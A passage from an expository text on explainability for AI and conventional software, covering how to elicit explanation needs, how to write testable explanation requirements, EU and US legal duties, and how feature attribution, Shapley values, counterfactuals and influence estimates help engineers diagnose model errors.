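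The developers first asked the clinicians what explanations they would need to trust the model. The clinicians could not say, even when shown mock-ups. The team then decided to show them the model's predictions for real infants, without explanations, and wait for questions. To protect the infants, the team showed each prediction only after the clinicians had decided on that infant's further care.

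The model predicted a risk of 1% for the first infant, and the clinicians agreed and asked nothing. It also predicted 1% for the second, but this time they were slightly worried. One asked, "Is it possible for me to see what the model has seen?" She wanted to compare its prediction with her own judgment.

The developers learned what form the comparison should take by watching three clinicians disagree about a video. The one who saw signs of cerebral palsy replayed a ten-second stretch and pointed at the screen, and after the third replay the others agreed with her. None of them put into words what they had seen, so the developers could hardly have learned of this procedure from an interview.

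The developers then built a graph of the predicted risk for each five-second window of the video. For the third infant, whose overall risk was 8%, the graph rose near the end. The clinicians replayed that part, noticed a clenched fist, and decided it was probably a coincidence. For the eighth infant, the model predicted a 76% risk, but the clinicians thought the risk was low. They watched the video again, did a further assessment, still concluded that the risk was low, and decided to follow the child more closely.

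The study involved only nine infants and a few clinicians. The clinicians' trust does not show that the model was right or that this kind of explanation leads to better decisions. It was enough for these clinicians to know which seconds to watch again, but the graph does not show what the network responded to within a window, and it may not have been the fist.

Sporsem and colleagues see a conflict between their results and the finding in *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?* that interviews are the most efficient method. The results are compatible if interviews work better with people who are familiar with the kind of software being discussed. Staff at a consultancy can describe their difficulties with personnel software, whereas the clinicians had no experience with a predictive model. *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?* also compared only interviews, focus groups and surveys,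 so it did not test whether observation works better.

### Engineers at Daimler Truck

Engineers sometimes avoid the difficulty of asking recipients by working out the explanation needs among themselves. Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026) studied this approach at Daimler Truck in *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*. Six engineers and two researchers worked on explanation requirements for Active Side Guard Assist, a driver-assistance function that watches the area beside a truck. They split into three groups, which used interviews, brainstorming and task analysis while thinking aloud. They then wrote the needs down as requirements and tried to validate them, again using three techniques for each stage.

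The participants did not agree on what an explanation was. The brainstorming group drifted into discussing more familiar properties of the system. The task analysis group had trouble finding where in a workflow an explanation belonged. The requirements the participants wrote for explanations overlapped with those for transparency and fairness, and nobody was sure how to measure them. By the validation stage, the participants were often discussing the wording of a requirement instead of whether the explanation would help anyone.

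These results are preliminary and come from eight people at one company. But every participant had worked with requirements and with AI, so inexperience alone is unlikely to have caused their difficulties. No drivers or legal experts took part, and the lack of legal experts made it harder to check the requirements against regulations. A group like this should agree on what it means by an explanation and then put its questions to the people who will receive one.

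### From a question to a requirement

Once the questions are known, a sentence template helps requirement writers remember who will receive the explanation. Sporsem and colleagues trace an early template to 2019, with blanks for the system, the group receiving the explanation, the context, and the aspect that needs explaining. *Elicitation and Documentation of Explainability Requirements* (2025) bases a template on the purpose and the audience. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares several definitions and combines them into one, in which an explanation is provably correct information that measurably helps a member of a target group understand something, in a given context and for a given goal.

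Adding "measurably" is useful because the writer then has to think of a test. "Provably correct" is harder to satisfy. Leue and colleagues want engineers to derive explanations from system models that have been proved correct. The braking rule is such a model, since anyone can calculate from it why the car braked. For a network that works on camera images, engineers have the weights but no proved description in terms a driver would understand, so they have to accept statistical evidence that an explanation is correct.

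A requirement should also state whether the recipient needs a rationale or a justification. In ISO/IEC's definitions, a "rationale" identifies causes that affected the system's decision, while a "justification" is information sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not the system used it. If the braking network responded to a cyclist's shadow, "There was a cyclist ahead" would justify braking, but it would not be the rationale. Both count as explanations, so a supplier asked only for an "explanation" could deliver either.

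ISO/IEC accept that an explanation for end users may favour comprehension, and aspects the users can control, over faithfulness, which is how closely the explanation matches what the model computed. Sheh and Monteath similarly think that a plausible account can be enough for the user of a service robot, but that investigators and people who check compliance need the true reason. The argument for plausible accounts is weaker when the user has to decide whether to rely on the system again. For example, if a car detects cyclists by their shadows, a driver who believes that it recognises the cyclists themselves will wrongly expect it to detect them on an overcast day.

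#### Guidelines for the wording

Obaidi and colleagues (2026) developed a guideline for wording requirements. They collected 24 properties of a good requirement from eight of the 70 papers they screened and from interviews with three developers. They dropped three that overlapped with others or did not concern wording, and 20 practitioners rated the remaining 21. The final guideline has ten properties: unambiguity, clarity, understandability, verifiability, readability, structuredness, singularity, objectivity, terminological clarity and completeness.

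Three of these properties matter most in an explanation requirement, while most of the others would improve any technical sentence. To make the requirement complete, the writer states who acts, what triggers the explanation, what the system does and what should result. To make it verifiable, the writer gives measurable criteria, such as times and percentages, and avoids words like "user-friendly". To make it singular, the writer puts each aspect in its own requirement.

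The practitioners also ranked correctness among the most important properties, but Obaidi and colleagues left it out. A reader cannot tell from the text of a requirement whether it matches the recipient's needs. The guideline therefore helps with wording only after someone has established the need.

Obaidi and colleagues then built the guideline into a tool that uses a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to draft requirements and check them against the ten properties. Six practitioners each wrote three requirements by hand using the guideline, then three with the tool. The average time fell 23.5%, from 1 minute 51 seconds to 1 minute 25 seconds. Because everyone used the tool second, some of the saving may have come from practice. The estimate was also imprecise, with a 95% interval from a 57% saving to none. When 18 developers compared the two sets, they found no significant difference in how well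 the requirements were written or how easy they would be to implement. The language model was already old by 2026, and a newer one might do better, but someone would still have to give it the recipient's question.

One of the worst-rated requirements from the tool called for explanations that would make a mathematics app's interface easier to understand, and suggested tooltips, an introduction for new users and clearer error messages. It did not state which parts of the interface were confusing, when the explanations should appear, or how to check that they worked. Another called for "error-free quantity information" in a shopping list, which only a correction to the program could provide.

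Users of the tool can respond to an explanation need with a direct reply, an explanation inside the product, or a change to the system that removes the need. A change to the system would have suited MCAS, because the pilots would have had less to understand if it had compared both sensors.

### Two requirements that engineers can test

"The system shall be explainable" does not specify who needs an explanation or what it must contain, so no test can show that a system fails to meet it. Suppose interviews and test drives show that after the car brakes by itself, the driver wants to know what it braked for, so that she can decide whether to leave automatic braking on. The rule-based controller brakes if the time to contact is below 2.0 s or if the vehicle ahead has sent a crash warning by radio. The learned predictor brakes if its output exceeds 0.5. The numbers in the requirements below are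 illustrative.

| | Rule-based controller | Learned predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The driver | The driver |
| Trigger | Automatic braking ends | Automatic braking ends |
| Content | Each condition that caused the braking: "Too close to vehicle ahead" or "Crash warning received" | A still camera image with an outline around the area that contributed most to the decision to brake |
| Time limit | On the display within 1 s | On the display within 1 s |
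| Acceptance test: is it correct? | Engineers replay 200 braking events, with each condition alone and both together. The display matches the logged conditions in all 200. | Engineers take 500 braking events that they did not use in training. Covering the outlined area brings the output to 0.5 or below in at least 450. Covering a random area of the same size does so in at most 25. |
| Acceptance test: does the driver understand it? | After 3 s with the display, at least 18 of 20 drivers new to the car can state why it braked. | After 3 s with the display, at least 18 of 20 drivers new to the car can state what the outline marks and that the car braked because of it. |

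The controller must pass every replay because its code contains the conditions, so any mismatch would reveal a programming error. For the network, engineers have no log of reasons to compare with the display. They can only test whether the outlined area affects the output, and they must agree in advance how often the outline may be wrong. Covering the area may produce a picture unlike anything in the training data, and the output could fall for that reason. Covering random patches for comparison reduces this problem but does not remove it.

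Neither requirement includes showing the driver how likely the system is to be right. The network needs a separate requirement for that, with its own recipient, trigger and test. Combining it with the network's existing requirement would make it harder to tell which one had failed.

The engineers should agree on the tests before they build the display, just as engineers working under DO-178C write tests from the requirements rather than the code. A team that has already built an outline tool will be tempted to choose a pass mark the tool can reach.

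### Two ways to get it wrong

A project that saves effort by giving everybody the same explanation may serve some of them badly. A regulator who receives only the driver's image learns nothing about the error rate or the training data. If the project adds those details, the driver has to search through them for the one item she needs. A display designed to be plausible can also mislead an engineer, because it may show a cyclist when the network responded to a shadow. The engineer might then add more pictures of cyclists to the training data, and the network could go on depending on shadows.

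Developers may also choose an explanation method before they know what each group needs explained. In the cerebral palsy project, specialists had worked on established techniques for explaining neural networks, but the results did not satisfy the clinicians. The developers later realised that they themselves wanted to know which patterns the model had found, because they felt responsible for its predictions. They also realised that they had assumed the clinicians wanted the same. The techniques might still have met the developers' own need if they had listed themselves as recipients.

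*How to choose an Explainability Method?* (2021) cites researchers who recommend that data scientists ask what a stakeholder wants to achieve, because it can be difficult to discuss technical solutions with stakeholders directly. Under EASA's objectives, the company likewise describes each group's needs first. It then identifies, under EXP-03, the methods that will meet those needs and states whether each method explains the model as a whole or a single output.

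## Checking which explanations the law demands

Suppliers must also meet legal requirements for explanation. Some laws apply only to AI or machine learning, so they cover the braking network but not the hand-written braking rule. Others apply to certain kinds of decisions, whatever software produces them.

The table shows how six rules stood in early December 2026. Aviation has separate approval rules.

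| Rule | Does it treat learned models differently? | Who gets what information? | Does it apply yet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Mostly. It covers AI systems, a group that includes most learned models and some expert systems. | Organisations that use a high-risk system get instructions. The people who oversee it get the means to interpret and override it. | No. It will from December 2027 or August 2028. |
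| EU AI Act, Article 86 | As above | A person whom a decision harms learns the system's role and the main elements of the decision. | Probably not in practice until December 2027 |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15(1)(h) | No | A person subject to an automated decision learns how the system used her data. | Yes, since 2018 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Yes, if their behaviour is "self-evolving" | Authorities get records on request. Operators learn what the machine will do and why. | No. It will from 20 January 2027. |
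| US certification rule for health records | Yes | Users of the software get 13 or 31 facts about each decision aid. | Yes, until 28 December 2026 |
| US test for clinical decision support | Not in its wording | Clinicians get the basis of each recommendation. | Yes |

### What the EU counts as AI

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and covers only "AI systems". Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, among other things, "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Recital 12, part of the Act's preamble, excludes systems that follow "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The braking network is therefore an AI system, but the hand-written braking rule is not. The network is still an AI system if its weights are frozen, because an AI system may adapt during use but does not have to.

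Outside these two clear cases, the definition of AI includes some hand-written software and excludes some learned models. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), early expert systems for medical diagnosis count as AI, although specialists supplied all their rules, because the program combines those rules to draw conclusions about a new patient. The Commission's examples of excluded learned models include those that speed up a weather simulation by approximating the physics of clouds, and those that predict network traffic so that a satellite can allocate its bandwidth.

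The guidelines are hard to apply to a new case. They list search methods among AI techniques but exclude a chess program that searches through possible moves. They count medical expert systems as AI but later mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". A long history of use can indicate that a system does only "basic data processing" and so is not AI, but a system's age has little to do with how well anyone can explain it. The small decision tree that brakes below 1.9 s probably counts as AI because its threshold came from data, even though a driver could read the tree.

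The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the definition authoritatively. A supplier whose product is near the boundary of the definition should record in writing why it thinks the Act does or does not apply.

### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The Act imposes no duties for most AI systems, as the European Commission points out. Articles 13 and 14 apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as scoring people's credit or selecting job applicants, or because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates. For cars and trains, however, the Act leaves the detailed requirements to the laws on those vehicles, so neither article applies directly to the braking network.

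Article 13 protects the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The provider, which developed it, must make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output, and must supply instructions for use. The instructions state the system's purpose, its accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm and, where appropriate, facts about the training data. Most of this is a system-level explanation. "Where applicable", the instructions also describe any ability the system has to provide information that explains its outputs, but the article does not specify a method. A provider could argue that a good account of the system's accuracy and limits is enough for the deployer to interpret a score of 0.83. A deployer that wants a reason for each score should therefore ask for it in the contract.

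Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people who oversee it in use can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system.

Article 86 gives people outside the organisation a right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone who thinks it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can require the deployer to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right does not cover systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as the water supply. Automatic braking is not in Annex III, so a cyclist whom a car failed to detect has no right to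 an explanation under Article 86.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The National Law Review reported both dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from Articles 13 and 14, but it applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, so it probably won't help anyone before December 2027.

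### A refused phone contract and the right to an explanation

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. The right applies when a machine alone makes a decision that has legal effects on a person or affects her to a similar degree. Under Article 15(1)(h), she can require "meaningful information about the logic involved". The article does not mention AI or learning, so the duty is the same whether the decision comes from a formula a person wrote or from a neural network.

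The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had judged, using an automated assessment, that she could not afford it. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the score it disclosed to her indicated very good credit. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she also needed the data the agency had used, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the intervals within which a factor's value stayed the same. In the expert's view, the agency would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same method over a year, so that she could check this information.

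The Court of Justice of the European Union set a different standard in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which gives the customer a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because a person cannot take them in. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the agency from explaining it. The Court suggested that a national court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation. An illustrative example is "You would have passed if you had lived at your address for two more years."

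For a learned model, the important words are "actually applied". In ISO/IEC's terms, the customer has a right to the rationale, and a plausible justification that the system did not use would not be enough. The Court also required Dun & Bradstreet to explain why it gave the customer and the phone operator different results, if the Vienna court confirmed that it had. An engineer can read a counterfactual off a simple points formula. With a network, the engineer has to change the data and run the model again, and many changes may reverse the result. Someone then has to choose which ones to report, and the judgment gives little guidance on how.

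The right covers both how the mechanism works and how it reached the result, so the company needs a system-level and an output-level explanation. If it wants to protect a trade secret, it must give the secret information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much of it the customer may see. An authority that holds the full method can also check whether the short explanation is faithful to it. An Austrian law that, as a rule, denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake is incompatible with the GDPR.

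Having an employee sign the decision does not necessarily free a company from the duty. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, an article by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, cites the same court's earlier 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA. Under that judgment, a credit score counts as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. But if a person really weighs the score against other evidence, the decision falls outside the rule and the customer loses this right.

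Article 86 of the AI Act will partly fill that gap, since it also covers decisions that people make with the help of a system's output. But it applies only to AI systems, and if Dun & Bradstreet's score really was an equally weighted sum of a few facts, the software that computed it may not count as one. The customer would then have a right to an explanation under the GDPR but not under the AI Act.

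### Machines with "self-evolving" behaviour

The EU Machinery Regulation, which covers factory machines and robots but not cars or aircraft, replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. The regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" before a manufacturer can sell them.

Suppose a metal press has to stop when a hand enters the danger area. One version uses a row of light beams and a written rule, and the other uses a camera and a neural network. Only the second could fall under the special rules, and even that is uncertain because the regulation does not define "self-evolving". A frozen network learned its behaviour but does not evolve after the sale, so a literal reading of the term excludes it. But the term's apparent purpose is to have someone independent examine behaviour that nobody wrote down,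 and a reading based on that purpose includes it. Until an authority or a court settles the point, a cautious manufacturer will assume the network is covered.

The regulation also requires manufacturers to ensure that control systems with self-evolving behaviour can record data on safety-related decisions. This data must remain available for one year. For all safety software, a log of interventions and new software versions must be available for five years after each upload. Both records are solely for a national authority to check that the machine conforms to the rules, so an injured worker has no right to them under this regulation.

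The recording duty does not specify which data would be enough. With the camera version of the press, an engineer could use saved images and outputs to replay the moment before an accident and check for a faulty cable or a wrong software version. She would still have to work out what in the image caused the network's error.

The regulation does more for operators in one respect. Where relevant, a machine with self-evolving behaviour must communicate its planned actions to them in a comprehensible way, for example "what it is going to do and why". Few technical laws call so directly for a machine to give its reasons. A network that detects hands can easily signal that it is about to stop the press, but to give the reason, it would need a description of the scene that both the machine and the operator can use.

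### Thirteen facts or thirty-one

US hospitals keep patient records in software that the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies. Healthcare Finance News, in *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*, reported that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software. In a rule known as HTI-1, ONC (2024) added requirements for decision aids, such as a warning about a patient's risk. The requirements cover aids that the developer supplies as part of the certified software.

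The rule divides these aids into two kinds. Evidence-based aids apply medical knowledge to data such as a patient's diagnoses, medicines and test results. Predictive aids use "algorithms or models that derive relationships from training data", according to the definition quoted in the National Law Review. For each kind, the developer must let users see a list of "source attributes", facts about where the aid came from and how it works.

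An evidence-based aid has 13 attributes, including the publication behind it, who developed and funded it, when it was last revised, and whether it uses data such as a patient's race, sex or date of birth. A predictive aid has 31 attributes, which also cover its intended patients and uses, its known risks, its training data, the steps its developers took to make it fair, its performance on outside data, and plans for maintenance. This list is often called a "model card". Developers must also manage the risks of predictive aids.

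The law's distinction between predictive and other tools roughly matches the one between learned and written software, and it does not depend on complexity. *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet Decision Support Interventions* (2024), from the health technology association HIMSS, lists two published scores, ASCVD for heart disease and APACHE IV for intensive care, alongside custom machine learning models. Both scores count as predictive because researchers fitted them to patient data, whereas a simulation does not if its makers chose the parameters themselves.

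#### Removing the model cards

In December 2025, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* proposed to remove 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria and to "fully remove" the model card requirements from another. The law firm Nelson Mullins (2025) described the requirements as some of the only federal transparency safeguards for AI in healthcare. The final rule of October 2026, HTI-5, kept most of the 34 criteria and removed only 14, but it did remove the model card requirements. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review for Congress, says the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for a few provisions that take effect on 1 January. Developers must therefore still provide model cards to their users for most of December.

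It is less clear whether the 13 attributes of evidence-based aids remain. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, describes the change as the end of predictive model cards. But the removed provisions that Pennic names include the paragraph containing both lists, which suggests that the 13 attributes are removed too.

*Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), a commentary on healthcare AI, summarises ONC's reasons for the proposed removal. ONC said that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for other federal rules. A large majority of commenters on the proposal opposed the removal. Some replied that the model cards' real readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software.

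The objection is strong. If clinicians don't open a model card during care, a duty to show it to them is aimed at the wrong people. The developers of the cerebral palsy model made a similar mistake about what clinicians wanted. But the information could still be useful to a purchasing committee with weeks to read it. The estimated saving of $1.55 billion doesn't settle the matter, because it covers the whole rule, not just the model cards. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again with every model update. A large hospital can probably insist on this, but a small one may have to accept what the supplier offers.

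### One clinical warning under both US rules

The other US rule comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, including some software. A 2016 law exempts decision support software from this regulation if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or certain kinds of signals. It must use medical information, either about the patient or general. It must support a clinician's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The clinician must be able to independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

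The FDA's latest guidance on these conditions dates from January 2026. To meet the review condition, developers should describe in plain language what the software is for, which inputs it uses, how its method works, what data the method is based on and how well it performed in validation. The software should also alert the clinician to missing or unusual patient data. The 2026 version is more lenient than its predecessor about software that offers a single recommendation. If only one recommendation is clinically appropriate, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules against the software merely for offering just one.

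Suppose a hospital wants to warn doctors when a patient may develop a blood clot in the leg, so that they consider preventive treatment. One option is a published scoring rule that gives 3 points for active cancer, 3 for an earlier clot, 3 for confinement to bed and 1 for an age of 70 or over, with a warning at 4 points (all numbers in this example are illustrative). A 74-year-old patient who is confined to bed scores 3 + 1 = 4, so the doctor sees a warning. The other option is a neural network that takes 200 values from the patient's record. For the same patient it outputs 0.11, which is above the threshold of 0.08, so the doctor also sees a warning. Assume that both versions meet the FDA's other three conditions.

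With the scoring rule, the screen can show the two items, their points and the publication. A doctor who saw the patient walking that morning can subtract the 3 points for confinement, which leaves 1, and dismiss the warning. She has reviewed the basis for the warning in a few seconds, so the software is probably not a device.

The network's developer can describe the training data and the error rate, but the doctor still does not know why the network warned about this patient. The FDA does not exclude machine learning from the exemption, and the developer could add a list of the values that contributed most to the output. The list would help only if it accurately reflected the network's calculation and the doctor could reach her own conclusion from it. If she has to take 0.11 on trust, the software is a device and the developer must meet the FDA's device requirements.

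Under the certification rule, the outcome for the scoring rule depends on where its points came from.

| How people made the warning | Certification rule, until 28 December 2026 | FDA review condition |
|---|---|---|
| An expert panel chose the points | 13 attributes | Probably met |
| Researchers fitted the points to patient records | 31 attributes and risk management | Probably met |
| A training algorithm fitted a network to patient records | 31 attributes and risk management | Hard to meet |

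The two rules give different results for the fitted score. The FDA's condition concerns what the doctor can check, and she sees the same screen whether a panel or a statistical method produced the points. The certification rule takes account of a problem that the screen doesn't show. If the researchers used records from patients who were mostly under 60, the single point for age may be badly wrong for a patient of 74, even though the doctor can easily add it to the total.

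The time a doctor has to act can matter more than the technique the software uses. If the warning concerned a stroke, which needs treatment within minutes, the doctor would not have time to review its basis. The FDA's guidance treats software that gives such urgent warnings as a device, even if it uses a simple score.

From 28 December, no federal certification rule will require the network's developer to disclose its training data to the hospital. A developer who wants the FDA exemption still has a reason to disclose it, because the guidance recommends describing the data. For aids outside the FDA's device rules, Nonalgorithmic describes the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare as the only binding protection left.

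### Should the duty depend on the technique or the decision?

The argument for duties specific to learned models is that they can require the information that matters for such models. A single list for both a panel's score and a network would have many empty fields, because the score has no training data and the network's developers have no guideline to cite. A learned model can also fail when all its code is correct, and a regulator who asks only for the evidence that suits conventional software will not find out why.

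Specific duties are also easier to enforce. Anyone can see when a developer has left the external validation field blank, but a general duty to explain the "logic involved" leaves more room for argument. An Austrian court found in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not told a customer enough, and more than five years later the Court of Justice was still deciding what the agency had to tell her.

However, the people affected by a system have the same interest in an explanation whatever technique it uses. Learning that a person had written the formula would not have helped the customer who could not get a phone contract. MCAS was conventional software, so a duty to explain only machine learning would not have helped the 737 MAX pilots.

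If a duty depends on the technique used, the law must also define that technique, and the Commission's difficulties with expert systems and chess programs show how hard that is. A supplier whose product barely meets the definition has an incentive to redesign it to escape the duty. The supplier might replace a small, readable decision tree with several thousand hand-written rules that nobody can follow, and then have less to explain.

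These arguments conflict less than they first appear to, because a law has to settle both when a supplier owes an explanation and what the explanation must contain. The stakes of the decision are a better guide than the technique to when an explanation is owed. The technique should affect the content, since a network's supplier has to answer questions about training data that the author of a formula does not face. The GDPR already works roughly this way, although it leaves the content almost entirely to the courts. The certification rule was more precise about content, but it applied to a wide range of aids regardless of how much harm each could do.

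A duty to explain may also reveal less than a duty to keep records of results. Nonalgorithmic describes a pilot in which Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinician review raised the figure to 84%. The clinicians approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not, or about 58%. The public learned this only because the government had kept records and a campaign group obtained them through a lawsuit. The figures do not prove that the clinicians were right each time, but they give an investigator a specific group of cases to examine. She could compile the same figures for a system built entirely from written rules.

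## Explaining single predictions to the engineers who must correct the model

Records of results can show an engineer which outputs were wrong, but she still has to decide what to change. In conventional control software, she traces the error to a line of code or a requirement. A learned model may have no faulty line, and she cannot sensibly correct individual weights by hand. She usually traces the error to the data, the labels, the training objective (the measure of error that training reduces) or the operational design domain (ODD).

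Suppose the braking network brakes hard for the shadow of a bridge. The table gives an illustrative cause of each kind.

| Where the search ends | What may have happened | What the engineer does |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Few training scenes contained bridge shadows. | Collects more of them |
| Labels | Some of the people who labelled scenes took shadows for obstacles. | Corrects the labels |
| Training objective | Training treated a needless stop as a very small error. | Gives needless stops more weight |
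| ODD | Nobody listed low sun as a condition. | Adds it and collects data for it, or switches the function off in low sun |

Most of these remedies require retraining, which can change every weight. The network may then fail on scenes it used to handle, so engineers have to repeat their tests after each attempt. An explanation is useful if it helps them choose the right remedy on the first try.

### The traffic cone and the helicopter

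Cima and colleagues describe an aircraft detector that consistently mistook traffic cones for helicopters. Its training images included the R66, a helicopter whose rotor sits on a roughly cone-shaped part. The detector probably made this mistake because the network had learned to treat that triangular outline as a sign of a helicopter.

If so, the fault is in the data. Adding pictures of cones labelled as background would probably stop the false detections whatever their cause, so it would not test the diagnosis. The engineer could test it by retouching the part under the rotor in the training images and retraining without adding any cones. If the new network no longer classified cones as helicopters, the outline was probably responsible.

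Cima and colleagues suggest connecting the cone to the R66 by searching for other images that produce a similar pattern of values inside the network. If the search returns R66s, the engineer has a likely cause of the error and a reason to think it is systematic.

### Which part of the picture mattered

A saliency map shows which parts of an image affected one output most. It is a kind of feature attribution, which scores each input by its contribution to the output.

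Occlusion is the simplest way to map which parts of an image affect a prediction. The engineer covers a small rectangle of the image with a plain colour, runs the network again and notes how far the output falls. She repeats this with the rectangle in other places until she has covered every part of the image. In an example from Cima and colleagues, the probability the network gave to "helicopter" fell to 0.91 with the rectangle in one place but only to 0.99 in another.

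The gradient method needs only one backward pass through the network, as in training, to calculate how the output would change with each pixel. If making a pixel one unit brighter would raise the output by 0.002, its score is 0.002. The scores are accurate only for very small changes, so they may not predict what would happen if a whole shadow disappeared from the image.

A third method, LIME, divides the image into patches of similar pixels and greys out random sets of them. It then fits a simple linear formula to the resulting outputs and uses each patch's coefficient as its score. LIME's developers used it on a small classifier meant to tell dogs from wolves. When the classifier misclassified a husky as a wolf, LIME's map highlighted the snow around the animal. As with the cone, an engineer could then check whether the wolves in the training images mostly stood in snow.

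Maps like these help most with false alarms. If the network misses an aircraft, there is no detection to explain, and Cima and colleagues think this may be the harder problem. A miss is also more dangerous than a false alarm, since it can lead to a collision.

### Dividing an output among the inputs

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. When applied to a model, they divide its output among its inputs.

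Suppose a learned model predicts a train's delay from two inputs, snow and crowding. It predicts 10 minutes with neither, 14 with snow alone, 12 with crowding alone and 20 with both. On a day with both, an engineer wants to know how much each contributed to the extra 10 minutes. The answer depends on which she adds first, so she tries both orders and averages the results.

| Order | Snow adds | Crowding adds |
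|---|---|---|
| Snow first | 14 − 10 = 4 | 20 − 14 = 6 |
| Crowding first | 20 − 12 = 8 | 12 − 10 = 2 |
| Average | 6 | 4 |

Snow receives 6 minutes and crowding 4. These add up to the difference between today's prediction and the starting point of 10 minutes, a property researchers call completeness.

The baseline was a day with no snow and no crowding. Suppose the engineer instead compares today with an ordinary winter day, which has half as much snow and no crowding. If the model's formula is 10 + 4A + 2B + 4AB, where A is snow and B is crowding, each running from 0 to 1, it predicts 12 minutes for the ordinary day. Raising only the snow to today's level gives 14, raising only the crowding gives 16, and raising both gives 20 as before. Snow's contribution is now 3 minutes, the average of 2 and 4, and crowding's is 5, the average of 4 and 6.

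Changing the baseline makes crowding the main contributor instead of snow, even though the model, the day and the prediction are the same. Both answers are correct for their baselines, so a report of Shapley values is incomplete unless it states the baseline.

With 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations to try, so software estimates the values from a sample. The best-known tool, SHAP, uses the training data as its baseline. Integrated Gradients, a related method, usually starts from a single example, such as an all-black image, and adds up the gradients on a straight path from that example to the real input. For the delay model, it gives the same 6 and 4 from the first baseline. An input that equals its baseline value always scores zero, so if the baseline is a black image, a black car's darkest pixels score zero even if they caused the network to brake.

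### Changing the input and running the model again

An engineer can also use a counterfactual explanation, which shows how the prediction would change if an input were different. The Court of Justice suggested this kind of explanation for credit scores. Without crowding, today's predicted delay would have been 14 minutes instead of 20. An engineer who mistook crowding's Shapley value of 4 minutes for the effect of removing it would have expected a prediction of 16 minutes.

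To produce a counterfactual, the engineer chooses the output she wants and searches for the smallest change in the input that gives it. She then has to check that the changed input could occur. This is easy for inputs such as snow and crowding, but in a camera image the smallest change may be a faint scatter of altered pixels that no real scene would produce. It is more informative to change something she can name, such as the bridge's shadow. She could remove the shadow with an image editor and, for comparison, retouch an equally large area elsewhere. If the first edit lowers the output from 0.83 to 0.10 and the second leaves it near 0.83, the network was responding to the shadow.

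The engineer still does not know why the shadow matters. The cause might be missing data, wrong labels or the training objective, and the edited picture would look the same in each case.

### Tracing an output to training examples

Data and labels are things an engineer can change, so it would help her to know which training examples were responsible for the error. In principle she can measure an example's influence directly. She trains the network once with the example and once without it, and compares the two outputs for the scene in question:

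influence of example z on scene x = f̂(x) trained with z − f̂(x) trained without z.

If the model's output for the bridge shadow is 0.83 when it is trained with a certain example and 0.79 when it is trained without it, that example's influence is 0.04. Measuring the influence of 100,000 examples this way would take 100,000 extra training runs, so researchers estimate it from gradients instead. They calculate how training on an example changes the weights, and how that change would affect the output for the bridge shadow. The engineer then looks at the examples with the highest estimates. If she finds shadows labelled as obstacles, she can correct the labels.

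The method has two weaknesses even when the estimates are accurate. First, training is partly random, so two runs on identical data might also differ by 0.04. Second, if the network learned the same outline from 500 pictures of R66 helicopters, removing any one of them changes almost nothing because 499 remain, even though the group as a whole has a large influence.

### Features inside the network

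Another approach is to look at what the network computes between input and output. Researchers have recently tried this on weather models, which they had previously explained mostly with attribution or attention maps. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026) points out that such maps do not reveal the features a model's computations use.

GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts the world's weather six hours ahead. It represents each of 40,962 points on the globe with a list of 512 numbers, which it updates in 16 steps. A single number usually responds to many unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each list from a few patterns at a time. For GraphCast, the autoencoder could use at most 32 of its 4,096 patterns for each list. Researchers call these patterns "features" and label each one by looking at where and when it is active.

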